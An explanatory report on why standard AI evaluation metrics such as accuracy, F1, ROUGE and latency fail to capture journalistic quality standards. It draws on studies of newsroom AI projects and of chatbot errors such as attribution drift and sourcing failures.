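# Computer-science metrics and professional quality standards in AI tools for journalism and other expert work

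## What do developers measure, and what do professionals mean by quality?

Reporters, doctors, translators, teachers and programmers now use AI tools for parts of their work, such as searching documents, summarising text and transcribing speech. Developers, meaning anyone who designs, builds or tests a tool, mostly judge these tools by metrics, which are rules that turn a tool's outputs or behaviour into a number. Professionals, who use the tools in an occupation with its own idea of good work, ask whether they could put their name to the result and whether the tool suits the way they work. The two judgements often differ. For *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at five Chinese news organisations. The six developers among them said that accuracy and speed had not captured what journalists wanted, which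 was tools that fitted into their routines and helped them make decisions. The developers had suspected this for a while, but no journalist had told them why the earlier tools disappointed.

### The developers' numbers

Take a tool that sorts leaked documents for an investigative reporter, marking each one as relevant or not. Every decision it makes falls into one of four groups: relevant documents that it flags (true positives, TP), irrelevant documents that it flags (false positives, FP), relevant documents that it misses (false negatives, FN) and irrelevant documents that it rightly leaves alone (true negatives, TN). Google, in its training material for developers, builds the basic metrics out of these four counts:

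- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all decisions that are correct
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged documents that are relevant
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of relevant documents that the tool flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average of the last two

Suppose the leak holds 10,000 documents and 100 of them matter to the story. A tool that flags nothing is useless, but its accuracy is 99% because it is right about the 9,900 documents that don't matter. Google warns its readers that accuracy can mislead in this way. A better tool flags 150 documents, 80 of which matter. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 99.1%, but its recall is 80%, its precision 53% and its F1 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall and stays closer to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

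Which of these numbers matters more depends on which mistake is worse. Developers can usually make a tool stricter, which tends to cut false alarms and increase misses, or looser, which does the reverse. A reporter who has to find every payment to a minister will accept many more false alarms than one looking for a particular contract. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where people from American newsrooms and journalism schools made much the same point about search tools, saying that the right balance of precision and recall depends on the task.

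Speed has its own arithmetic. A language model, the kind of program behind most current writing tools, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a guide from the chip maker, gives the basic formula for latency, the time a user waits:

end-to-end latency = time to first token + generation time

The time to first token is the time from sending the request to seeing the first piece of the answer, and the generation time is the time from then to the last piece. Longer answers take longer, so developers also report the average gap between tokens, which is the generation time divided by one less than the number of tokens. In *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft set of definitions, Gaikwad (2026) complains that developers use "latency" inconsistently, and a figure measured on the server leaves out the network delay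 that a figure measured on the user's machine includes. None of these measures includes the time an editor spends checking the answer.

Summaries have no single correct wording, which makes them harder to score. The ROUGE measures, from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), count the words or word sequences that a machine's summary shares with a human-written one. Recall is that count divided by the length of the human summary, and precision is the count divided by the length of the machine's summary.

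One widely used industry test combines these measures. MLCommons, an industry consortium, times a small language model as it summarises CNN and Daily Mail stories. In the standard version for online services, the first token must arrive within two seconds and the rest at no more than 100 milliseconds each, roughly 480 words a minute. The "accuracy metric" is ROUGE, and the pass mark is 99% of the score from a reference version of the same model. Engineers can use the test to check whether a faster set-up has damaged the model. MLCommons designed it for people choosing and tuning hardware, so editors can learn very little from it about whether the summaries are fit to publish.

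### The case for simple metrics

Developers have decent reasons for liking such measures. Once someone has written down the right answers, scoring takes only computer time. The same outputs always get the same score, and companies can compare results without coordinating. The test just described is called *MLPerf Inference*, and its founding paper, *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), shows what shared rules make possible. The first call for entries brought in more than 600 reproducible measurements from 14 organisations, covering over 30 systems of very different design. A panel of editors would probably struggle to do anything comparable.

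In *Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism*, Nishal, Li and Diakopoulos (2024) call for tests specific to journalism but accept that quicker methods are easier to use at scale. Close studies of people using a tool tell researchers more about a particular setting, but are hard to repeat often enough to keep up with new models. The quicker methods, they argue, capture a generalised notion of quality and break work into isolated pieces.

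*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact match at least in part, a rule that gives credit only when the output is identical to the recorded answer. Human ratings appeared in 13.0%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Simple metrics are attractive because they make results easy to compare, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so the comparisons are often less reliable than the percentages suggest.

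### What a professional standard contains

A professional standard is what members of an occupation require of work before they will put their name to it. Journalists have repeatedly written theirs down. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) groups the principles in its *Code of Ethics* (2014) under four headings: seek truth and report it, minimize harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. SPJ revised the code in 2026, partly because of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*, the revision includes a new line stating that speed, technology or medium "do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness". The 2014 text already ruled out speed and format as excuses.

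SPJ asks journalists to verify information before they release it and to use original sources where they can. PBS, the American public broadcaster, tells producers in its *Accuracy* guidance that breaking news and controversial claims generally need at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record. It also tells them never to assume that generative AI output is true.

Attribution lets the audience judge the source of a claim, and PBS expects producers to know where each fact came from and why that source is reliable. Journalists should also provide context, and SPJ asks them to take special care not to oversimplify in summaries. Fairness includes giving people a chance to answer accusations against them. Accountability means that a named person or organisation takes responsibility for what is published and corrects mistakes promptly and prominently.

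News judgement, the decision about what is worth reporting, is harder to find in the codes. Nishal and colleagues mention surprise, controversy and timeliness among the values that guide editors, and note that the definitions remain fluid. A journalist in the Chinese interviews said, "We decide what is important not based on algorithms but on human judgment".

Much of this list concerns how somebody did the work, which the finished text may not reveal. Two reporters could write identical paragraphs accusing a company of fraud when only one of them had called the company for a response and got none. A metric based only on the text would score the paragraphs the same, while an editor would hold back the one by the reporter who never called. The principles also conflict with each other. Participants in the workshop that Li and colleagues studied said timeliness competes with accuracy and accountability,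 because a newsroom in a hurry may skip the human review. SPJ calls its code a guide rather than a set of rules, and asks people to read it as a whole. Adding up separate scores for each principle would miss how the journalist weighs them against each other, which the code leaves to the journalist's judgment.

### Two meanings of accuracy

Developers measure accuracy as the share of outputs that match the recorded answers. A journalist in the study by Xiao and colleagues said that "Accuracy is not just about getting the facts right", then discussed interpretation, audience and editorial standards. PBS similarly defines accuracy to include honesty, fidelity to facts, and enough context to avoid misleading the public. One of its examples of inaccuracy is a quotation that misrepresents what the speaker was asked. An editor could make a broadcast inaccurate in this sense by pairing an answer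 with a different question, even if a transcription tool got every word of the interview right.

Metrics can also mark down answers that professionals might accept. If the answer key holds a mayor's name and the tool answers "the mayor of Lyon", exact match scores the answer as wrong, though a reporter might be happy with it.

Accuracy scores also average over many answers, but journalists are accountable for each story they publish. A tool that is right 98 times in 100 has a respectable score, yet a reporter who publishes one of the two wrong answers must correct it. Journalists expect to make some mistakes, which is why their codes cover corrections.

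Journalists also don't all mean the same thing by quality, so a developer who asks for "the journalistic definition" may get several. At the workshop, some participants thought that a tool used inside the newsroom could be less accurate than one whose output goes straight to the public. Another said that journalism is "not a uniform industry for bias, or accuracy".

### How a test relates to the work

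Four terms help in discussing whether a test score deserves a professional's trust.

*Ground truth* is the set of answers that developers have recorded as correct. For news summaries, these answers often come from journalists. XL-Sum, a collection described in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, pairs BBC articles with summaries by the articles' authors. Each "correct" summary is therefore one writer's choice for one outlet, and a good editor elsewhere might have led with something else. Workshop participants kept asking who counts as an expert in deciding what is correct, and suggested the audience, editorial staff and the legal team.

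Developers compare models using a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the XL-Sum articles and a rule that scores new summaries by ROUGE would make a benchmark.

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Suppose the human summary reads "Police have not charged the mayor" and the machine writes "Police have charged the mayor". All five of the machine's words appear in the human version, so its single-word precision is 100%, and its recall is five words out of six, or 83%. The score correctly measures shared wording, but it doesn't show whether the summary is trustworthy. Here the machine has reversed the meaning, and publishing its sentence as a headline could lead to a lawsuit.

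Broad labels can also hide differences between tasks. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) compared two tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI had promoted for better visual reasoning. In the magazine's own tests, the model did slightly better at establishing who took a photograph, when and where. The investigative group Bellingcat found it markedly worse than an older OpenAI model at working out a photograph's location. A single score for "visual reasoning" would have misled one of the two newsrooms. Newer models have since replaced both, but the problem with broad labels remains.

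*Ecological validity* is the extent to which a test resembles the conditions in which people use the tool. The news stories in the MLCommons test average 778 tokens, a few hundred words of finished prose. A local reporter may instead have a 300-page budget in a badly scanned file, and may rewrite the instructions several times after seeing the output. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues said an evaluation should consider the size and format of documents, the stage of editing and the user's skill with instructions. Many wanted to know how a model would do on their exact task.

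### Three ways to go wrong

When professionals reject a tool that scored well, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The developers may have measured the wrong quality. The clearest example is measuring word overlap when the goal is a faithful summary. Leaving out a "not" would barely lower the score, even if the test used more articles or more realistic ones, so the team needs a different metric.

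Developers may also measure the right quality under the wrong conditions. For example, editors and developers might agree to judge a fact-checking tool by its recall, the share of false claims it catches. The developers test it on tidy published articles, but the newsroom runs it on live transcripts full of half-sentences and misheard names. The recall measured on articles may not hold for those transcripts. In this case, the team can keep its metric and test the tool on transcripts instead.

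The remaining possibility is that nobody has said what quality is wanted. One developer told Xiao and colleagues that journalists "never explained what quality of output they expected", only that they needed a tool in some area. Another had to guess and built the tool to computer-science criteria. When it fell short of journalistic standards, this developer refused to take the blame and attributed the failure to poor communication. Better testing cannot fix this, since there is no agreed standard to test against. The problem is also easy to mistake for a badly chosen metric. Google notes that accuracy is often the default for unspecified models doing unspecified tasks, and a developer without instructions will tend to use it. To tell the two problems apart, someone has to find out what the journalists asked for.

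## What goes wrong between journalists and the people who build their tools?

The developer who had to guess what journalists wanted was one of 26 people whom Xiao and colleagues interviewed for about an hour and a half each. The group included 17 journalists, six developers and three data annotators, who label the examples used to train a model. All 26 had spent more than a year on AI projects that brought these roles together. Nine of them (five journalists, three developers and an annotator) then met online for three workshops. They looked for practical fixes in the first, questioned how their newsrooms worked in the second, and imagined better arrangements in the third.

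The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals. They relied on what these people told them and did not test any of the tools. The study is therefore good evidence of how the two groups see each other, but weaker evidence of how good the tools were.

### Why the newsrooms hired their own developers

Before AI, journalists learned to make charts themselves, using software that journalism schools already taught. For virtual reality, a newsroom would form a temporary team with an outside studio. AI was harder to learn, and its use spread from single projects into data gathering, recommendations and audience analysis. All 17 journalists in the study accepted outsourcing a particular project, but they objected to handing a whole news process to a technology company.

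Journalists were also unhappy with what the companies delivered. According to newsroom staff, the companies judged a product by computer-science measures such as the efficiency of its algorithms, while journalists judged its output. The buying process probably widened the gap. Governments generally funded the large systems, and one journalist explained that such projects need a clear objective from the start, while she tends to begin with a vague idea and develop it as she goes. The two sides seldom met after that. Journalists found the companies' reports hard to follow and so could give little useful feedback. A company could then show good figures for a system whose text journalists found mechanical, or whose analysis of readers' moods gave editors nothing to use in planning coverage.

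Companies were less interested in the small tools that newsrooms wanted for everyday searching and writing, because these brought little money or prestige. Xiao and colleagues interviewed nobody from the suppliers, who might give a different account, perhaps that they had built what the contract specified.

### From request to newsroom

Newsrooms brought developers closer to journalists by hiring them, but this did not solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues describe five stages in the life of an in-house tool, and the newsroom's idea of good work can be lost at any of them.

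The newsrooms first taught people what was possible, through lectures and workshops on the uses and prospects of AI in journalism, sometimes with examples from past projects. A developer could attend all of these without hearing what an editor would refuse to publish.

Next, a senior journalist sets the task. One developer said that senior journalists usually know what they want, such as audience analysis or a way to find sources, but are vague about how it should work. The developer turns the request into an engineering problem and has to choose something to measure. If no one mentions the journalistic standard at this point, the developer's measure replaces it.

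Developers then lead the design while journalists watch or comment. One journalist said her newsroom had deliberately reduced journalists' involvement because people who try to lead experts in another field will make mistakes. Her reasoning makes sense for choosing an algorithm, but what the algorithm should optimize for is partly an editorial question, and a newsroom that stays out of the design leaves that decision to the developer too.

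Journalists use the parts of a tool that help them. One found a text generator good for writing headlines and adapting stories to different platforms, and had no interest in using it for anything else. Journalists tended to avoid features that needed a lot of editorial checking, such as writing whole articles. A developer who saw only how often people opened the tool could reasonably think it had succeeded.

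Journalists had little reason to make an effort in the last stage, looking back. One senior journalist hoped that AI would improve the newsroom's work but thought it would not matter much if it didn't, as long as the tools caused no disruption. The journalists' complaints reached the developers only through the researchers' workshops.

### Three tools that missed

A journalist asked one of the developers for a tool to "enhance news fairness". The developer asked whether that meant equal representation or avoiding biased language, and the journalist replied, "Just make sure it's fair". A tool for equal representation might count the space that each side of a dispute receives, while a tool for avoiding biased language might look for loaded words. An article could give ten lines to a company and ten to its critics, and still call the critics a mob. Neither tool would check whether people accused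 of something had a chance to reply, which is part of what SPJ means by fairness. The developer can't know which score to improve until the journalist chooses.

Another request was for a tool to reduce *selective exposure*, the tendency of readers to pick news that agrees with what they already think. The developer built a recommender, a program that chooses which articles to show each reader, and made its choices more varied. As the developer remembers it, the journalist complained that the aim had been to get readers to engage with diverse perspectives, "not just more random recommendations". If a reader only opens articles in favour of a new motorway, adding recipes and football would make the recommendations more diverse by a simple count of topics. The journalist seems to have wanted such a reader to see and read an article against the motorway. That is harder to measure, and it might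 well reduce the site's clicks.

A journalist told Xiao and colleagues that developers sometimes meet the initial requirements only on the surface. His example was an audience analysis that reported how many comments were positive, neutral or negative. He could not see how this would help him write anything, and called such work technically impressive but practically useless. Even if the program sorted every comment correctly and found that 62% were negative, the reporter still wouldn't know what readers were angry about, whether they had spotted a mistake, or whether one of them might be worth calling as a source. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the purpose of the analysis was missing from the request.

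The first two stories come from developers and the third from a journalist, and the researchers don't report interviewing the other party for any of them. The journalist who asked for fairness, for example, may remember explaining the request clearly.

### Who should have said something?

Developers say that nobody told them what output to aim for, while journalists say that the tools did only what the request literally said. They can both be right. A reporter may recognize a useless analysis on sight but be unable to describe a useful one beforehand, which leaves the developer with little to build to. Still, the journalist could have explained earlier what the comments were for, and the developer could have shown someone ten sample results before building the rest.

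Differences in rank made it harder for developers to raise problems. One senior journalist said that editorial decisions come first and that developers are there to support them, not to challenge them. One developer complained of joining projects after the key decisions, when there was little room to suggest alternatives or point out limitations. Another described an "unspoken rule that journalists know best", and hesitated to mention better solutions because of it. All six developers were between 26 and 30 and had at most five years in the news industry, while the three senior managers among the journalists had between 16 and 25 years. Developers were the most likely to know that a tool could not do what an editor hoped, but they were badly placed to say so while the tool was still easy to change.

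Xiao and colleagues record wider participation than these complaints suggest. They list ten of the 17 journalists as having worked on the design of a tool, and four of the six developers as having helped to define a task. One of those four is the developer who complained of arriving too late, so a person can evidently take part in a stage without having much influence on it. Journalists had authority over what to build and whether to use it, and developers over how to build it. Deciding what counts as a good result requires both groups' knowledge, but neither group was clearly responsible for that decision.

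The study cites the journalism researcher Lynge Asbjørn Møller, who found the opposite imbalance, with developers dominating the building of news recommenders because they worked largely apart from journalists. By contrast, the AI and Automation Lab at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk grew out of a data journalism team that already mixed programming with reporting. A member of the lab explains in the Reuters Institute's *This newsroom has been experimenting with AI since 2020* that this helped newcomers without a journalistic background settle in. This is an insider's view, and it doesn't establish that the lab's tools turned out better.

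The annotators were the least involved in these conversations. They told the researchers that they had never attended specialised training, a formal meeting on a tool's design or a consultation about problems in the data. One spent ten hours a day labelling news data without knowing what the data was. Models are trained on labels like hers and often tested against them too. If a reader's comment praises an article but attacks the minister who appears in it, whether an annotator should mark it as positive or negative depends on what the journalist wants to find out. Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether the lack of training and consultation made the labels worse. They also list nine of the 17 journalists as having supplied annotations, so some professional knowledge did reach the data.

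### Trading zones and boundary objects

The study uses the idea of a *trading zone* to describe what these newsrooms lack. The historian of science Peter Galison used the term to explain how physicists with very different training managed to work together. In a trading zone, people with different expertise agree on enough to exchange work and pursue a common goal, even if they still disagree about what the work means. They often rely on a *boundary object*, which both groups can use but each understands differently. One example could be a spreadsheet of 50 sample summaries, which an editor would read as copy to accept or reject and a developer as a set of test cases. They could go through it together row by row without first agreeing on what news is.

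The developer and the journalist both used the word "fairness," but it gave them nothing concrete to examine together. It therefore did not work as a boundary object, which is something people from different fields can use to coordinate their work.

Seth Lewis and Nikki Usher had earlier applied both ideas to journalists and programmers in *Trading zones, boundary objects, and the pursuit of news innovation* (2016). They studied an online "Learning Lab" in which 60 people tried to improve journalism with open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and change. The lab was part of a partnership between two American foundations, Knight and Mozilla. The partnership reached its high point at a London festival, which Usher and Lewis reported from in *Lessons from #Mozfest* (2011). People came to the lab with distinct ideas about news and technology, which converged in some places, diverged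 in others, and eventually blended around the ambitions of making news more open about its process, more participatory, and more reliant on social networks for selecting stories.

That is a more hopeful result than the Chinese one, but the conditions were easier. People came to the lab because they already wanted to change journalism, and they were discussing what it might become. An editor and a developer who agree that news should be participatory can still disagree about whether a particular summary is fit to publish. Open-source culture also influenced the lab's ambitions a good deal, so programmers were bringing their own values into journalism, while the Chinese developers were trying to work out what journalists valued.

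### Glossaries, prototypes and practice cases

Most of the remedies from the Chinese workshops are proposals. One was a shared glossary, in which journalists and developers would agree on what words such as "fairness" and "engagement" mean to each group. It would have helped the developer with the fairness request choose between equal space and neutral wording, but it would have done little for the audience analysis, where everybody presumably understood the term "negative comment".

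In the meantime, people make do with analogies. Four workshop participants described doing this. One of them, the developer who had received the fairness request, thinks of news fairness as balancing the weights in a model. The analogy gives the developer somewhere to start, but it can easily lose the journalist's meaning, because a balanced model could still produce the article about the mob.

Workshop participants also suggested training in which journalists and developers would work through hypothetical scenarios together. The newsrooms already had lectures, but the joint exercises were only a proposal. Looking much further ahead, participants imagined a translation engine that would take in the word "fairness" and return metrics, datasets and design options, though somebody would still have to choose among the metrics. They also imagined a simulator that would show how a design choice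 affects the newsroom and its readers.

Rough prototypes are the most promising of the suggestions. All nine participants wanted future research to find ways to make them part of newsroom work. A developer would make a simple version from the journalist's first description, and the journalist would try it and ask for changes or abandon it. This suits journalists who recognise bad output more easily than they can specify good output, because it gives them something to react to. One journalist said in the second workshop that seeing a prototype helps people work out what they need. But Xiao and colleagues do not report that any newsroom has built and tested a tool this way, and they do not compare such tools with those built in the usual way.

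A prototype doesn't have to function to be useful. Nishal, Lee and colleagues, in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, showed 20 science journalists four hypothetical writing tools and asked about them. The journalists were willing to give up control selectively, depending on what the tool would do. A developer could learn that much before writing any code. (Other projects go a step further and have professionals write grading criteria together.)

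Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) found in *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* that putting working prototypes into real newsrooms brings its own difficulties. They first interviewed 12 journalists from Finnish and international outlets, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine. The journalists felt overwhelmed by posts on the messaging service Telegram. They wanted filtering, translation and short summaries, and insisted on links to the original posts so that they could check the context. The researchers then built a program that largely met these requests. Every morning it collected a day's posts from over 170 Telegram channels and produced summaries in English and Finnish, with links.

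Maltezos and colleagues then invited more than 30 journalists to try the prototype, and 11 joined. The summaries arrived through Slack, a workplace chat program that several of the journalists did not normally use, and a few admitted to skipping the instructions. The researchers could see that people were opening the reports, but they received no comments through the feedback channels or a survey. They had followed the Chinese workshops' recommendations by asking about needs first and giving working journalists a prototype, yet they still could not find out what the journalists thought of it. They might have learned more by sitting with a few users for a morning than they did from the survey.

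### What the BBC tried

Developers at the BBC watched people work. For *A Question of Design*, Gutierrez Lopez, Porlezza and colleagues (2022) studied the broadcaster's London newsroom between September 2019 and April 2020. They spoke to 11 journalists and five developers there, observed some of the journalists at work, and also interviewed six journalists at *The Times*. Two of the BBC developers were experienced journalists who had changed careers. One explained to the newsroom what the tools did and why they might help, and the other joined the data scientists' regular meetings to act as a translator. Content editors spent a few weeks inside the data science team. The developers also based discussions with editorial staff on documents that set out how a model worked, which are a fair example of a boundary object in use.

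Working this closely seems to have changed at least one technical decision. The head of one data science team said it had chosen "less performing" models because they complied better with BBC values. The team had worked with editorial staff on the rules its models should follow, and was drawing up a checklist based on the broadcaster's public service mission. It could put a professional standard ahead of a metric only because the developers knew enough about the standard when they compared the models. The evidence is one person's description, without figures for how much performance the team gave up.

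Even so, one of the former journalists called editors' choice of content "something of a secret sauce" that developers could analyse only to a certain extent. The BBC teams therefore left such decisions to people and built tools that supply them with information.

Yet many journalists did not use what the developers made. One journalist the researchers observed had an audience-analysis system built by a team in the study. She used it to check how many views a story had, but not for more advanced analysis, because using that to change stories would take too much effort for the kind of work her team did. She also preferred tools with foolproof instructions to ones that would take her off the rota for two hours of training. By contrast, a very simple transcription tool caught on because it was useful and took little effort. The BBC's methods may keep a tool in line with the newsroom's values,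 but a busy journalist also has to find it worth using.

Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues warn that their account may over-represent the developers, all of whom had strategic roles in designing new technology. Later research suggests that few of the BBC's journalists helped design their tools. According to Newstex's *How the AP and the BBC navigate AI in newsrooms*, Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones studied the broadcaster's use of AI between 2020 and 2023 and found that most journalists were "users of pre-made tools". AI seemed invisible and abstract to them, so they could hardly object to how it was designed.

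### Would it help if journalists owned the tool?

Many newsrooms have no developers and use tools that companies sell. For *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten people at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe about AI and how they would want to take part in its adoption. The interviewees cared less about performance and efficiency than about keeping editorial control, who would be accountable, and whether the newsroom would treat their participation as real work or add it to their existing workload. The researchers use the term *perception gap* for the difference between people's formal opportunities to participate and the influence they believe they have. Outside suppliers widen this gap because journalists can comment on the buttons and menus but cannot change the training data or the model's objectives.

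The most ambitious answer is for journalists to own their tools. In *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) used a form of co-design, in which future users help shape a tool, to explore what a language model controlled by journalists would look like. They interviewed 20 people, from reporters and union organisers to executives, and showed them an invitation to join the Newsroom Tooling Alliance. The researchers were open that the alliance did not exist. They wanted people to criticise the plan, and they revised it in response.

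In the resulting proposal, news organisations form a cooperative whose members contribute articles for training, vote on what the model may do, and check its output. If they voted for automatic sports reports, members would check that the reports had correct scores, treated men and women athletes in equally empowering ways, and included the necessary context. Staff data scientists would build the tools, but the people who asked for a tool would decide what counts as good and grade the results, which nobody had clearly done in the Chinese newsrooms.

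The interviewees expected conflict between members of the cooperative. One newsroom might want a use that another strongly opposed, and big organisations had reason to sell their archives to a technology company instead. Some interviewees also doubted that the cooperative's model could compete with commercial ones. Tseng and colleagues had planned to build a working demonstration, but decided they needed to understand these obstacles first. Nobody has yet shown that a model owned by journalists would serve them better.

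In April 2026, some of the same researchers brought about 40 journalists, researchers, developers and organisers together for a workshop to look at smaller steps. Shared software looked easier to build and adopt than independent models, according to *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, 2026). One example was LibreChat, a free chatbot interface that a newsroom can connect to its own archive and give its own instructions. This gives journalists some control over how a tool behaves, though someone else still supplies the underlying model.

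### What carries over from China

Some of the problems Xiao and colleagues describe are specific to China. One journalist said the newsroom was responsible to "the Party and the state" as well as to its readers. An accurate, clear and useful summary could still be politically unacceptable, and a small mistake could have severe consequences. But the government also expects news organisations to innovate, and a senior journalist described showing off AI projects during official inspections. One developer admitted not knowing whether the industry wanted innovation or caution.

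These pressures could distort what the study examines. A newsroom that needs something to show inspectors has a reason to commission a tool that no reporter asked for, and little reason to find out why reporters ignore it. Political requirements may also be awkward to spell out in a specification. That may be what lay behind "Just make sure it's fair", although the study contains no evidence of this and vagueness would explain the remark equally well. Because these pressures may have affected how the journalists behaved, it would be rash to assume that journalists in London or Chicago are as unforthcoming.

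Outside China, the pressure to adopt AI is usually commercial. Some of the people Tseng and colleagues interviewed were working on projects that were funded by Microsoft and OpenAI and came with access to OpenAI's products. One of them said her organisation was trying to keep its journalists from becoming dependent on a single company's tools. Newsrooms can refuse a funder much more easily than a government, but pressure from either can lead them to adopt a tool before anyone has said what it should do well.

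The findings from the Chinese study that apply best elsewhere are those that need no political explanation. Journalists at the BBC also struggled to put editorial judgement into words, and those who tried the Telegram tool were just as silent about its faults. Newsroom hierarchy probably varies more, since Møller found that developers can dominate. The Chinese study also covered only leading organisations that employ developers. For a local paper that has none, the experience with outside suppliers is more relevant.

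## Why can an accurate tool still fail a professional?

A local paper that buys its tools from a supplier usually has little except the supplier's scores to judge them by. Those scores can be correct and still be a poor guide, partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some do far more harm than others.

### Some mistakes cost more than others

Suppose a reporter has an archive of 1,000 documents, 20 of which are newsworthy. Tool A flags nothing. Tool B flags 60 documents, 18 of them newsworthy. The developer could make tool B stricter, so that it flags only ten documents, nine of them newsworthy.

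| | Documents flagged | Newsworthy ones found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | undefined | 0% |
| Tool B | 60 | 18 of 20 | 42 | 95.6% | 30% | 90% |
| Tool B, stricter | 10 | 9 of 20 | 1 | 98.8% | 90% | 45% |

Tool B has the lowest accuracy because it makes 44 mistakes (42 false alarms and two misses), while tool A makes 20. A reporter searching the archive would still choose tool B, because she would read 60 documents instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 stories. The stricter setting has the best accuracy, but with it she would miss nine more stories in exchange for reading 50 fewer documents.

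Her preference depends on her loss from missing a story, *m*, and her loss from reading an irrelevant document, *f*. Her total loss is 20*m* with tool A, 2*m* + 42*f* with tool B, and 11*m* + *f* with the stricter setting. Tool B is better than tool A once a missed story is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an irrelevant document, and better than the stricter setting once the ratio passes about 4.6. If a document takes five minutes to read, tool B is the best choice as long as a story is worth more than 23 minutes of her time. Ranking the tools by accuracy treats *m* and *f* as equal.

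Now suppose the newsroom connects tool B to its phone app, so that every flagged document sends an alert to readers. It would send 60 alerts, and 42 would be false alarms. Each false alarm would damage readers' trust and perhaps lead to a libel claim, where before it only took up five minutes of a reporter's time, and the newsroom cannot take an alert back once people have read it. With *f* that large, tool A comes out ahead in the sum, but only because it never sends an alert, which makes it useless as an alert service. Even at the stricter setting, one alert in ten would be wrong. An editor should check the flagged documents before anything goes out.

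Some researchers sort errors by the harm they could cause. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots, which the Dewey Square Group carried out for an American nonprofit. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. In one case, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Deadlines that were too early by the same number of days would have been equally inaccurate, but would only have led the voter to register sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

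### True sentences that mislead

A text can also mislead even when each of its claims has a basis in the sources. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three AI tools on 300 documents about the American legal fight over banning TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The five test questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a detailed question about particular court cases. Each tool answered them using 10, 100 and then all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence for *hallucinations*, plausible statements that a model produces without support.

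Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that looks up passages in the user's documents and cites them.

Some hallucinations described a document in ways its text didn't support, such as calling a filing "intended for legal practitioners". Others left out who had made a claim, which the researchers call attribution drift. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. If the senator said that TikTok endangers national security and the tool wrote only "TikTok endangers national security", a program that checks whether the claim appears in the documents would find it there. But the reporter wouldn't know who made the claim, and if she copied the sentence, her newspaper would present the senator's opinion as fact.

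The paper's title slightly understates the tools' errors, many of which were ordinary falsehoods. Hagar and colleagues rated half of the hallucinations as moderate, which on their scale means clearly false but plausible, and another 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as a response to Chinese policy, though the document it cited did not mention Chinese policy. Several hallucinations contained made-up quotations. The study covered one topic and 40 answers, with a single grader, so it is better evidence that attribution drift occurs than of how often it occurs.

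A far larger study turned up the same fault in answers to everyday questions about the news. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, working in 14 languages. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.) Their journalists graded 2,709 answers on five criteria:

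- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, or whether the source that the assistant gives supports the claim
- the distinction between opinion and fact
- editorialization, meaning opinions or value judgements that the assistant adds and that readers might credit to the broadcaster
- context, or whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer

The journalists found a significant issue on at least one criterion in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Opinion presented as fact and editorialization each affected 6%. More than half of the answers with a significant issue therefore had no significant problem with accuracy, even by journalists' standards.

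Accuracy would also have been little help to a newsroom choosing between the assistants, which all had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. They differed more on sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT, the next worst.

Some of the examples show how a small change to a sentence can make it misleading. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", but its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's explanation as undisputed, although several economists had challenged it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, although the criticism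 came from other people. In a companion toolkit, the EBU and BBC list further faults that an accuracy score would not capture, including an over-confident tone.

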